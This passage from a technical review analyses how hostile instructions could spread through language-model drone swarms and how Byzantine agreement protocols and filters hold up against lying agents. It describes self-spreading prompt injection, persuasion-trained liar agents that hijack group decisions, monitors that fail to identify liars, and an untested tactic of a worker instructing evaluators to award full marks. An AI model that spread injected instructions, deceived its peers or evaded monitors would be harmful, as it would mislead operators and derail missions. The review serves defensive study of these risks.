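Keeping R below 1 therefore prevents a lasting outbreak after an isolated hostile message, such as one written on a sign that a single drone flew past. It only limits the damage from a captured drone, so the swarm would also have to identify drone 4 and stop accepting its messages.

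Nobody has measured b or d for a drone swarm. In the experiments with text-only agents, the first infected agent in the paired meetings infected its contact 61 per cent of the time, which suggests that b could be far above 0.05 for a susceptible model and a carefully designed text. For a resistant model, b might be close to zero. The value of b depends on whether the deceived agent repeats the instruction and whether the reader adopts it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, depending on the model, assistants adopted the hostile goal 69 to 100 per cent of the time after reading an infected file. But infected assistants often left the hostile content out of the files they wrote, and uninfected assistants came across it only 18 to 55 per cent of the time when they read a file.

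The chance of recovery is just as uncertain. Clearing a drone's memory helps little if its teammates' message logs still contain the instruction. In the same simulations, one infected file spread the infection to new readers over 41 steps.

### Broadcasts, bottlenecks and identical models

In the model, a drone's neighbours are the drones whose language models read its messages, not all the drones within radio range. In a swarm of ten, each drone has nine neighbours if every language model reads every broadcast, but only three if each reads reports from just the three nearest drones, even though its radio may receive the rest. Designers can limit spread without changing the radio by using ordinary code to decide which reports reach the language model.

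A drone that reads only three reports knows less about which cells the swarm has searched, so two distant drones might search the same cell. All ten drones could reduce this duplication by using a fixed numeric field to broadcast which cells they have finished, while sending free text only to a few neighbours. A captured drone could still report false cell numbers, but it couldn't put a sentence in that field.

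Spread depends on the shape of the network as well as the average number of neighbours. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first infected coding agent message only one teammate, adoption across the team was low, because the instruction had to get through that teammate to reach anyone else. A drone that relays messages between two halves of a swarm could be a similar bottleneck. It would be a good place for a filter, but also an attractive target for an adversary to capture.

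The number of others that each member infects also varies widely around the average. In the simulations with 30 assistants, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20 per cent that infected the most others caused 69 per cent of the infections. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant with the most others reading its files. In a swarm, a team leader or relay drone would probably have the most readers.

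The simple model of spread also treats each contact as an independent chance event, but ten copies of one language model may react to the same message in the same way. Huang and colleagues set their language models to always choose the most likely output, which removes most of the random variation between copies. Real drones would still differ in what they had seen and read.

Suppose nine drones hear a broadcast and each has a 5 per cent chance of being deceived. If their reactions are independent, there is a 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37 per cent chance that the broadcast deceives at least one drone, and almost no chance that it deceives all nine. If they react identically, there is a 5 per cent chance that it deceives all nine, and otherwise it deceives none. The broadcast deceives an average of 0.45 drones in both cases, but one message is a realistic threat to the whole swarm only if the drones react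 identically. An adversary who can first test messages on a copy of the model would look for one that deceives every drone.

A mixture of models would make this harder. Suppose five of the ten drones run a model that is immune to a particular instruction, and each drone still has six neighbours. A deceived drone would have an average of 6 × 4/9 = 2.7 neighbours that it could deceive, which would lower R from 1.5 to 0.67. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found that instructions developed against one model often worked on another, so two models won't necessarily have different weaknesses. Different models might also misunderstand each other's ordinary reports more often.

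### The nearest tests on drones

Research on attacks against language models in drone systems does exist, but it concerns routes other than messages from one drone to another.

*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) examines false observations rather than self-propagating instructions. It builds on an earlier attack in which an adversary altered data to redirect a swarm coordinated by a language model, which substantially increased packet loss. The false data had a valid format and described something physically possible, so a format check could miss it. The proposed defence includes comparing reported signal loss and energy use with independent predictions based on the drones' flight paths and the sensors' positions.

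*LLM-Enabled In-Context Learning for Data Collection Scheduling in UAV-assisted Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a related attack on a model that schedules which ground sensors a drone collects data from. The attacker manipulates the prompt so that the model favours compromised sensors. This attack can achieve its goal without one drone influencing another.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) comes closer to peer messaging, with a language model on each of three drones and one ground vehicle. In its motivating example, a planner retrieves intelligence containing a hostile note during a surveillance mission, then divides a prohibited task among the vehicles. One drone collects coordinates, another takes pictures, the third records details of communications, and the ground vehicle finds access routes. Each action is permitted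 on its own, so checking any single vehicle would not reveal the coordinated harm the instruction could cause. However, the instruction reaches the planner through the retrieved note rather than a report from another vehicle.

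## What agreement protocols guarantee

A swarm could try to contain a captured drone by acting only on decisions its members reach together. Computer scientists have studied such consensus mechanisms for more than forty years and have proved how many members that send false messages a group can tolerate. The proofs apply to any computers that meet their assumptions, including drones. The assumption that the number of such members stays below a fixed limit is doubtful for drones with language models.

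Suppose the ten search drones need a common heading to fly to the next valley together. An honest drone follows the protocol. A Byzantine drone may do anything, including reporting one heading to drone 2 and another to drone 7. Agreement means that all the honest drones choose the same heading. Validity means that their choice depends on what the honest drones proposed, so if they all propose 90 degrees, a Byzantine drone can't make them choose 270. Termination means that every honest drone eventually decides. A protocol with only some of these properties is easy to write but useless. For example, drones that always fly north satisfy agreement and termination but lack validity because they ignore every proposal, while drones that wait forever never disagree but lack termination.

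### Why ten drones tolerate three liars

The standard result comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to the others. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. If each general takes a turn as commander and sends his own opinion, every loyal general ends up with the same list of opinions and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

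One lying drone can prevent a group of three from agreeing. Suppose drone A sends an order to drones B and C, which then tell each other what they received. C received "advance" from A, but B tells C that A sent "return". Either B is lying or A sent two different orders, and C can't tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. C has to obey A in case A is honest, and B has to obey the order it received for the same reason. If A is the liar, C advances and B returns.

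The same problem defeats any larger group in which a third of the members lie. If nine drones could tolerate three liars, three computers could each simulate three of the drones and so tolerate one liar, which is impossible. Without signatures, a group of n members can therefore tolerate f liars only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Ten drones can still reach agreement if up to three of them are captured. A drone that crashes or has a broken sensor also counts towards the three, so ordinary faults reduce the number of captured drones the swarm can tolerate.

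Four drones are enough to tolerate one faulty drone, meaning one that sends false messages. The commander sends its order to the other three, each of them repeats the order it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three versions it has. If one of the three is faulty, the other two still have two correct copies each. If the commander is faulty, all three have the same set of versions and so reach the same result.

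Tolerating more liars takes more rounds of repetition. For n participants, f of them liars, Lamport and colleagues put the number of messages at up to (n − 1)(n − 2)...(n − f − 1). Ten drones with three liars among them could therefore need up to 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to agree on what one drone sent, although they could combine many of these into one transmission.

### Deadlines and radio links

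The proof assumes that every message from an honest member arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when a message is missing. Noticing a missing message requires a deadline. If μ is the longest time a drone can take to produce and deliver a message, and τ is the largest difference between two honest drones' clocks, a drone that starts the procedure at time T₀ must wait until

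T₀ + k(μ + τ)

for a message that k drones have sent in turn. With a delay of up to 0.2 seconds and clocks within 0.05 seconds of each other, a message that passes through four senders needs one second. After that, the drone uses a default, such as holding its position. The delay includes the time to write the message, so deadlines have to be longer if a language model writes it.

Without a deadline, a drone can't distinguish a silent teammate from a slow one. Lamport and colleagues report that synchronized clocks, or something equivalent, are necessary even if all a traitor can do is fail to send messages.

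In the procedure without signatures, a radio link broken by hills or interference looks the same as a faulty drone, so the limit of three covers faulty drones and broken links together. With only ten drones, that procedure also needs every drone to have a direct link to every other. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a later result that relaxes this requirement. To tolerate three drones that send false messages, the network has to stay connected after the loss of any six drones.

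### What signatures change

With digital signatures, B can't invent an order from A, because B doesn't have A's private key. If A signs two different orders, B and C can compare them and prove that A lied. Both then follow the same rule for conflicting orders, such as holding position. Lamport and colleagues show that signatures make the problem solvable with any number of traitors. Ten drones could tolerate up to eight traitors, since agreement requires at least two honest drones.

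Every member must be able to check the signature. Pairwise keys leave the limit at three, because drone 7 can't use its key to prove to drone 9 what drone 2 sent. If the whole swarm shares a single key, receivers can't even be sure who sent each message.

Signatures ensure that all the honest drones receive the same list of values, but they don't make the values true. Even with signatures that can't be forged, a swarm of ten that decides by majority vote can tolerate at most four liars, because five can force a tie and six can win the vote.

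### Filtering out false headings

The drones may need only very similar headings, not identical ones. Lamport and colleagues prove that this approximate agreement has the same 3f + 1 limit as exact agreement, but drones can reach it with a much simpler procedure.

Suppose nine honest drones propose headings from 86 to 94 degrees, one degree apart, while drone 4 reports 270. The nine honest drones' headings average 90, but the mean of all ten is (9 × 90 + 270) / 10 = 108. If the drones keep averaging and drone 4 keeps reporting 270, the others move to 108, then to about 124, and gradually approach 270.

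A resilient filter discards extreme values before averaging. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes one called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. From the values it receives, each drone discards the f highest above its own, or all of those above its own if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value and repeats the process.

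With f set to 1, a drone heading 90 degrees discards 270 and 86, and the remaining eight values average 90.5. The drone heading 86 has no lower value to discard, so it drops only the 270 and gets 90. After one round, all nine honest drones are within half a degree of each other. Their headings keep getting closer but may never become exactly equal, so designers have to choose a gap at which the drones stop. (This treats headings as ordinary numbers, which works near 90 but not near north, where 359 and 1 average to 180.)

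LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the honest values never leave their starting range, provided that no drone receives values from more than f liars. This holds for any network shape, but a liar can still influence the result within that range. In their simulation of 14 connected nodes, a malicious node pulled the others out of their starting range under plain averaging. The filter prevented this, but the node could still have chosen where in the range they agreed. Drone 4 has less influence in a swarm where every drone hears every other. Whatever it reports, a drone heading 90 degrees will end the first round with a value between 89.5 and 90.5 degrees.

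A result within the range of the honest drones' values can still be a bad one. If half the honest drones propose a heading of 60 degrees to pass a radio mast on the left and the other half propose 120 to pass it on the right, an average of 90 could take them into the mast. The filter suits decisions where any value between the honest ones is acceptable.

### Why the filter needs a robust network

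The filter can fail even when no drone sends false values. Suppose eight drones form two groups of four, and each drone receives values from every other drone in its own group and from two in the other. One group is heading 80 degrees, the other 100, and f is 2. Each drone receives two values that differ from its own and discards both as extremes, so the groups never agree. This network is well connected by the usual measure, since five drones would have to be lost to split it.

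LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of drones, at least one group contains a drone that hears from r or more drones outside its group. If each drone has at most f lying neighbours, and each liar sends everyone the same value, a (2f + 1)-robust network is enough for the filter to work. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains that new information then reaches at least one of any two groups, which prevents a stalemate.

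If all ten drones hear each other, LeBlanc and colleagues' conditions imply that the filter can handle three Byzantine drones. It can handle four if every drone is certain to receive the same broadcast, because a compromised drone then can't send different messages to different drones. Planning for three is safer, since a captured drone may be able to send separate messages.

### A robot swarm that excluded its liars

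In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested a related method on real, small wheeled robots without language models. The robots drove at random over black and white tiles and had to agree on what percentage of the floor was white. The correct answer was 25%. In the main test, the Byzantine robots always reported 0%.

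The robots kept a blockchain, a shared record of which each robot had a copy. A majority of a fixed list of robots had to agree before anything was added to it. A program stored in the blockchain collected the robots' estimates, rejected outliers and combined the rest. Robots paid tokens to submit an estimate and earned tokens if the program accepted it. All the robots also received a token allowance, but at longer and longer intervals, so those that kept submitting false estimates ran out of tokens and could submit no more.

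When nine of 24 robots reported false values, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points in five runs with real robots and in 20 simulated runs. A plain average of nine zeros and fifteen correct answers of 25 per cent would be 15.6 per cent, an error of 9.4 points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of which reported false values, the median error stayed below 3 points.

Nine liars is more than the seven that the 3f + 1 rule allows for 24 members, but this doesn't contradict the proof. The rule covers the worst possible liar, while these liars only sent false estimates and didn't attack the blockchain, which also used digital signatures. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter liars could get around their program. The program also misjudged honest robots. In one run, two of them earned far fewer tokens than the others because their early estimates were inaccurate.

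These robots agreed on a single number. A false report of 0 could distort the swarm's estimate, but it couldn't make an honest robot start misreporting the tiles.

### How one liar can become four

Suppose drone 4 sends a heading of 270 along with a sentence explaining why the others should follow. Ordinary code can sort the headings and discard the 270 as an outlier. It can't identify an extreme sentence the same way, so if a language model has to judge the sentence, the model must read it.

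*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts W-MSR for text-only agents. Each agent's model scores its neighbours' answers, and the agent discards up to f of those that score lower than its own. The agent then writes its next answer in a separate model call that excludes the discarded text. But the model scores all the answers in a single call, so a hostile answer might raise its own score or lower the others.

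Classical agreement protocols don't guarantee protection against malicious instructions. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty device may supply a meaningless input, and that their method ensures only that every processor uses the same input. A protocol can therefore work as designed while delivering a compromised drone's hostile instruction word for word to every honest drone.

The sentence can also push the number of faulty drones past the protocol's limit. Suppose it deceives drones 2, 7 and 9, whose models then also propose 270. Nobody has captured these drones, but they count as faulty because they no longer choose headings as the protocol requires. The swarm now has four faulty drones and can tolerate only three. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a similar danger in business software, where one compromised agent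 can spread malicious intent through other agents' trust in it.

The table shows the effect on W-MSR with f set to 3. For simplicity, every honest drone starts at 90 degrees and every faulty drone keeps reporting 270.

| Faulty drones out of ten | Plain mean, first round | Honest drones' heading with the filter, first round | Honest drones' heading with the filter, after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
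| 1 | 108 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 144 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 162 | 116 | 270 |
| 5 | 180 | 141 | 270 |

The filter removes every false heading when three drones are faulty, but with four, one false heading survives each round and gradually pulls all six honest drones to 270. Setting f to 4 would protect against four faulty drones but not five, and would rely on every drone receiving the same broadcasts.

An adversary who captures drones individually needs a separate success for each one, but a self-propagating instruction could deceive several after a single capture.

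### When the guarantee still holds

The guarantee can still hold if drones exchange only values that can't compromise the recipient. For example, a heading field that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 359 can't hold a sentence. If ordinary code reads the field, filters the values and steers the drone, drone 4 can report a false heading but can't spread malicious instructions through that field.

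The guarantee can also hold when drones exchange sentences, as long as the total number of faulty drones never exceeds f. The theory allows the adversary to choose its victims while the protocol is running, up to a fixed limit. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) studies this kind of adversary.

Other work lets the set of faulty members change over time. In *Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network* (2017), the adversary can choose new victims every round, with no limit on the total number. Members it releases count as non-faulty again but may still hold data it altered. Similarly, a deceived drone could stop following a hostile instruction but still have it in its notes.

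Recovery of this kind can lower the number of faulty drones a swarm tolerates. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2016) reports that agreement requires n > 3f in one model of moving faults, but n > 5f or n > 6f in two others, which differ in what members know about their own past corruption. A swarm of ten could tolerate three faulty drones at a time in the first model but only one in the other two. In the earlier illustration of spread from a captured drone, the average number of faulty drones, including drone 4, was 2.4 when each drone had three neighbours and 4.8 when each had six. The lower average would be within the limit only in the first model, and the actual number could by chance be higher.

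Fewer links between drones would slow the spread of a malicious instruction, but drones need many links to reach agreement when some of them send false information. A swarm could meet both needs by broadcasting headings as numbers and sending sentences only to a few neighbours. This would work only if each drone's navigation code computed its heading without input from its language model. Otherwise, a drone deceived by one neighbour's sentence could still send a false heading to the whole swarm.

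## How language-model agents perform when a member lies

Classical agreement protocols assume that honest members follow a fixed rule. A language model choosing each drone's next proposal may not follow any rule reliably, even when nobody has attacked it. Researchers have begun to test groups of language models in which some members lie. The tests described below all used text-only agents, not real or simulated robots or drones.

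A liar can stall a group, so that the honest members never agree on a decision, or hijack it, so that they agree on the decision the liar wanted. Suppose the ten search drones are choosing which valley to search next. If they stall, they hover and drain their batteries, and the missing walker could die. But the operator can see that something is wrong, and a designer can program a default such as returning to base. If they are hijacked, they all fly to the wrong valley, and the failure is harder to detect because the swarm's own records show a successful decision.

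### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a very easy task. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on one of those starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. In each round, every agent sent all the others a number and a short written justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two fairly small open models.

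When every agent is honest, a few lines of ordinary code can solve this task in one round, for example by having each agent adopt the lowest number it has seen. The language models succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without a liar. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent for groups of four agents to 33.3 per cent for groups of sixteen.

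Warning the agents about liars made it harder for them to agree. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4 per cent of runs when its instructions didn't mention malicious agents, but in 59.1 per cent when they said some might be present, even though none were. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, a short warning made coding agents almost immune to self-spreading ideas. A similar warning in a drone swarm might therefore protect against hostile text but make it harder for the drones to agree.

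Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest agents running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of liars. They report that even one liar made the success rate collapse. A classical protocol could handle up to three liars in groups of this size. Most failures were stalls, and the honest agents rarely agreed on an invalid number.

The game's design favoured stalls. The liars were told to prevent agreement, so they had no number of their own to promote. Their votes also counted, and with four liars, stopping took eight votes out of twelve, so all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round unless a liar joined them. The honest agents' instructions were also inconsistent. One line said all agents had to propose the same number, which a liar can always prevent, while another said only the honest ones had to. Clearer instructions might have led to fewer stalls.

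The liars may also have influenced which number the group chose, even though the rate of invalid agreement was low. A result was valid if it matched any honest agent's starting number. If one honest agent started with 12 and another with 48, a liar could tip the group towards 48 and the result would still count as valid.

In a classical agreement protocol, a value that a majority has accepted is final, but *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that language models may agree by coincidence and then change their answers as they continue to reason. A drone swarm would need ordinary code to record the decision and prevent the models from reopening it.

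### A conventional filter around the model

Anand and Pappas used a similar game to test whether a resilient filter could help. They ran 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and added increasing numbers of liars. The agents exchanged only numbers and saw only those from the previous round. Some liars pushed towards 0 and others towards 50, to split the honest agents into groups. The classical condition for agreement with B liars is 15 + B ≥ 3B + 1, so agreement should be possible with up to seven liars.

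The filter is ordinary code that runs before the model reads anything. If V is the list of received values and f is the number to remove from each end, the model sees only

sort(V)[f : |V| − f]

which means the sorted list without its first f and last f values. Suppose the ten search drones have to agree on a height between 0 and 50 metres, and an adversary has captured two of them. With f set to 2, one round would work like this:

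1. Each drone broadcasts the height that its model proposed. The eight honest drones send 18, 20, 21, 22, 24, 25, 27 and 30, and the captured ones send 1 and 49.
2. The code on each honest drone sorts the ten numbers and removes the two lowest and the two highest. This removes 1 and 49, but also the honest proposals of 18 and 30.
3. The code puts the other six numbers in the model's prompt, along with the drone's own current height.
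4. The model proposes a new height, perhaps 23, which the drone broadcasts in the next round.

If all the drones receive the same ten numbers, this simpler filter leaves them with the same six, which probably makes it easier for the models to pick the same answer. With W-MSR, the filter described earlier, different drones may discard different values because each drone compares the values with its own.

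The table shows the percentage of runs in which all the honest agents ended on the same number. The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | No liars, no filter | Two liars, no filter | Two liars, filter | Four liars, no filter | Four liars, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

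Each figure comes from only ten runs, which may be why the unfiltered agents at a temperature of 0.5 seem to do better with four liars than with two. But the benefit of the filter is too large and consistent to be due to chance. In a test with 30 runs per condition, the filtered agents agreed almost every time, even with more than seven liars. But these liars pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas expect that a liar who stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it.

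A swarm's designer won't know in advance how many drones an adversary will capture. When the filter removed six values from each end, the agents agreed in every run with zero, two or four liars. Without the filter, they agreed in only 60 per cent of the runs with no liars. The filter therefore seems to help with the models' ordinary coordination problems as well as with lies. It helped much less in a network where some agents couldn't hear each other directly, because the unfiltered agents there already did well with up to four liars.

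Success in this study means only that the honest agents ended on the same number. If the liars had drawn all fifteen to 49, that would have counted as a success, so the test can't distinguish a hijack from a good decision. The classical proof also doesn't fully apply, because it covers only agents that compute their next value with a fixed formula, and a language model can read six numbers in the twenties and still propose 45. A designer who wants the guarantee can have ordinary code average the six numbers instead, which would lose nothing for a decision as simple as a common height.

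### Filtering answers written in text

Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) is Lee and colleagues' adaptation of W-MSR for written answers. Each agent's model solves the problem itself, then scores its own answer and each neighbour's answer from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be correct.

Suppose drone 7's model scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the drone may discard up to two answers. Three answers score below its own, so it discards the lowest two, 0.4 and 0.2. It adds the other two, with their scores, to the model's next prompt. The prompt instructs the model to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it judges its own to be correct.

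The agent reading an answer scores it, so a liar can't improve its rating by claiming to be certain. If an agent has no more unreliable neighbours than answers it may discard, every answer it keeps is guaranteed to score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This doesn't guarantee that the answers are true, and the agent will keep a false answer if its model scores it highly.

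Most tests used seven agents. Four ran a stronger model, two ran a weaker one and one was a liar. They exchanged answers to maths or general-knowledge questions for six rounds, over three types of network. Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that gives more weight to agents that report more confidence. The table gives results for the network in which every agent received answers from every other agent. The two middle columns show how often the majority of honest agents was right at the end, and the last column shows the average accuracy of the stronger agents.

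| Questions | Majority right with CP-WBFT | Majority right with SAC | Stronger agents' accuracy before and after SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems, GPT-4o mini | 49% | 78% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 general-knowledge questions, GPT-5 | 17% | 83% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 maths contest, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0% | 77% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 maths contest, GPT-5.6 Sol, three liars | 10% | 93% | 100% → 93% |

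SAC did far better than CP-WBFT, but the comparison favored SAC because CP-WBFT relies on honest reports of confidence and the liar always reported full confidence. A fairer test would also include agents that read every answer unfiltered.

The last column suggests that in these tests the stronger agents would have done slightly better by ignoring the other agents. On the HMMT problems, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly on their own, but only 93 per cent after six rounds of messages. In another test, which used small open models on 500 maths problems, exchanging messages helped the weaker agents improve from 42 to 55 per cent and the stronger ones from 68 to 72 per cent.

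The liar in these tests was also crude. It repeated a weak model's answer to an unrelated question, which should be easy to score low. A more careful liar could imitate an honest answer, and honest answers vary a lot. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation among agents that judged claims and explained their reasoning. A program represented the meaning of each explanation as a direction in space, and the angle between two directions showed how much the explanations differed. A filter could then reject any explanation too far from the centre of the group.

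The filter accepted explanations up to 0.65 radians from the centre, but a tenth of the honest ones were at least 0.99 radians away. The attacks, which kept the popular verdict but corrupted the reasoning, had median distances of 0.58 to 0.85 radians, depending on the type. A limit strict enough to exclude most attacks would therefore have excluded many honest explanations too. A simpler check based on word choice caught 38 to 80 per cent of attacks while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest answers. Requiring a stricter output format also reduced the variation among honest answers about twentyfold, which made the attacks easier to detect. This is a good reason, besides protection against malicious instructions, for drones to report in fixed fields wherever they can.

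### Evaluators that score the answers

Some designs separate the agents that write answers from those that judge them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes one called DecentLLMs. It has no leader, because a dishonest leader can repeatedly delay a decision. "Worker" agents answer a question independently, and "evaluator" agents then give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic.

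Each evaluation is a point in a space with five dimensions. To combine the evaluations of one answer, the system finds their geometric median, which is the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them:

s = argmin over z of (‖z − A_1‖ + ‖z − A_2‖ + ... + ‖z − A_n‖)

Here, A_k is the set of five scores from evaluator k. One absurd evaluation moves this point much less than it would move an average. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

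In one example, eight honest evaluators running eight different models scored ten answers, one of them from a dishonest worker. The honest evaluators gave the best answer between 66 and 100 points and the dishonest answer between 0 and 39. Jo and Park then added dishonest evaluators, which gave the dishonest answer 100 points and every other answer 0. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose the dishonest worker's answer.

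Eight of the fifteen evaluators were still honest at that point, so an honest majority wasn't enough. The ordinary median of the total points would still have selected an honest answer, because the best honest answers would have scored 66 and the dishonest one 39. The geometric median probably failed because the seven dishonest evaluators gave identical scores and so pulled it in exactly the same direction. The honest evaluators disagreed about the individual criteria, so their pulls partly cancelled out. Jo and Park recognize that disagreement among honest evaluators makes the method more vulnerable. They tested only one question here, though, and the failure point could differ for others.

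The system correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from a standard test, compared with 64 and 50 for two voting methods with a leader. The latter two figures assume the leader's answer was barely good enough to win the vote, so they may underestimate how well such methods usually do. Even honest evaluators made mistakes. In the example, they gave one wrong answer a combined score of 83 and a correct one 56.

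The dishonest workers inserted advertisements into their answers and changed numbers, which evaluators could easily spot. A worker might do more damage by telling the evaluators, in its answer, to award full marks. Every evaluator reads every answer, so one successful instruction could compromise several of them at once, and in the example seven were enough. Jo and Park didn't test this attack, but they did use different models for the evaluators, which might make one instruction less likely to work on all of them.

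### Stalled groups and hijacked groups

Whether a group stalls or is hijacked depends partly on its decision rule. DecentLLMs always selects the highest-scoring answer, so it can't stall as long as the evaluators respond in time, but it can select the liar's answer. Berdoz and colleagues' game stops only with a large majority, which makes it harder to hijack but easier to stall.

Xu and colleagues found an example of this trade-off in their own protocol. Eight honest agents voted on whether the evidence supported a claim. Five said it was insufficient and three said it supported the claim. Two liars joined the three, making the vote 5–5, and the protocol's published tie-breaking rule chose the honest minority's verdict. The result had a valid certificate with enough signatures. Two liars among ten is within the classical limit of three, but classical validity gives no protection here because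 the honest agents disagreed from the start. The fix was to require a winning margin of at least one vote, so liars who force a tie now prevent a verdict instead of choosing it.

The outcome also depends on what the liar is trying to do. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, tested only liars that tried to stall agreement. Three honest agents running GPT-4o had ten rounds to meet at one position on a line. They succeeded in 95 per cent of runs without a liar, 86 per cent with a liar that followed written instructions, and 83 per cent with one trained to prevent agreement. One liar did much less damage here than in the game with Qwen3-14B, though these groups were smaller and used a different model.

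Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) then trained a much stronger liar in *Persuasion from Within*. They built a model that predicted how the honest agents would react to a message, and used it to train the liar and to choose its best message in each round. In the line game, with honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate fell from 46 to 14 per cent. W-MSR raised it only to 23 per cent, far below the nearly perfect results in Anand and Pappas's tests. This may be because the liar had learned which positions and messages would keep the others apart, instead of simply pushing towards the extremes.

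A second test measured hijacking directly. Three honest agents and one liar debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and the liar argued for a particular wrong option. The majority of the honest agents chose the right answer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent without a liar. In 68.5 per cent of the debates, the majority chose the liar's option and a language model monitoring the debate failed to identify the liar. At most 74 per cent of the debates ended without a correct majority, so nearly all of those failures were hijacks.

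The monitor correctly identified the liar in 13 per cent of debates. When there was no liar, it accused an agent 20.5 per cent of the time, so an operator would have little reason to trust its accusations.

Existing defences helped only partly. The honest agents' average accuracy under attack was 25 per cent without a defence, 32 per cent with CP-WBFT, 37 per cent with SAC and 46 per cent with W-MSR. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack raised accuracy to 69 per cent, about the same as without a liar. Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the liar to overcome any of these defences, so a determined adversary might do more damage.

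To win the majority, the liar had to persuade at least two of the three honest agents. The agents it persuaded then gave the false answer too, so a filter set to tolerate one liar could receive the same false answer from two or three agents. This resembles one captured drone deceiving several others, but the liar persuaded agents to change their answers to one question, whereas an injected malicious instruction might change their task or make them pass the instruction on.

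No liar in these studies tried to inject instructions, although most of them could send text that other agents would read.

| Study | What other agents read from the liar | What the liar did | Would the results reveal a hijack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | A number and a short justification | Tried to prevent agreement | Only if the number wasn't an honest starting number |
| Anand and Pappas | A number | Pushed towards one extreme | No |
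| Lee and colleagues | A written answer | Repeated answers to unrelated questions | Partly, as wrong majorities, but the liar had no target answer |
| Jo and Park | A written answer or a set of scores | Added advertisements, changed numbers and gave false scores | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | A position in a standard message, or free text | Tried to prevent agreement | No |
| Ju and colleagues, debate | An argument for one option | Persuaded agents to choose that option | Yes |

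The agents in Anand and Pappas's game exchanged only numbers, so a malicious instruction could not spread between them. The results of the studies that used free text are best read as showing only the damage from lies.

### Has anyone proved that classical methods cannot work?

Jo and Park use a classical broadcast protocol to make sure that every evaluator receives the same answers, and the geometric median to combine the scores. Chu writes in a survey of agent security that they prove groups of language models need ways to verify each other that no classical protocol provides, but their paper contains no such proof.

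Chu also argues that classical guarantees don't apply because they assume agents whose behaviour is deterministic and verifiable. This is partly right, since the guarantees do assume that honest members follow the protocol, and a model that chooses its own next value may not. But they don't assume that liars follow it. A designer can also keep the model's randomness out of the protocol by having the model produce only a proposal, which ordinary code then signs and broadcasts before counting the votes. The experiments show that language models often fail to reach agreement by themselves, but they don't prove that no protocol could help.

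### From text-only agents to drones

The difficulty of reaching agreement would probably carry over to drones, because a drone's language model reads the same kind of prompt as a text-only agent. If a model struggles to agree on a number in a simulation with perfect communication, there is little reason to expect it to do better in flight. The success rates themselves may not carry over, since several of the models were small or are now old, and GPT-4o was much better at reaching agreement than the small Qwen models.

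Time is a bigger obstacle. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 2.2 kilometres in that time. SAC needs n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, so ten drones would need 130 calls for six rounds, or 13 each. Each drone would write an answer in seven of its 13 calls. At 100 tokens per answer, the writing would take about a minute on a small onboard computer like the one tested for *LLM2Swarm*, which produced 10 to 12 tokens per second. Reading and scoring the other drones' answers would take more time.

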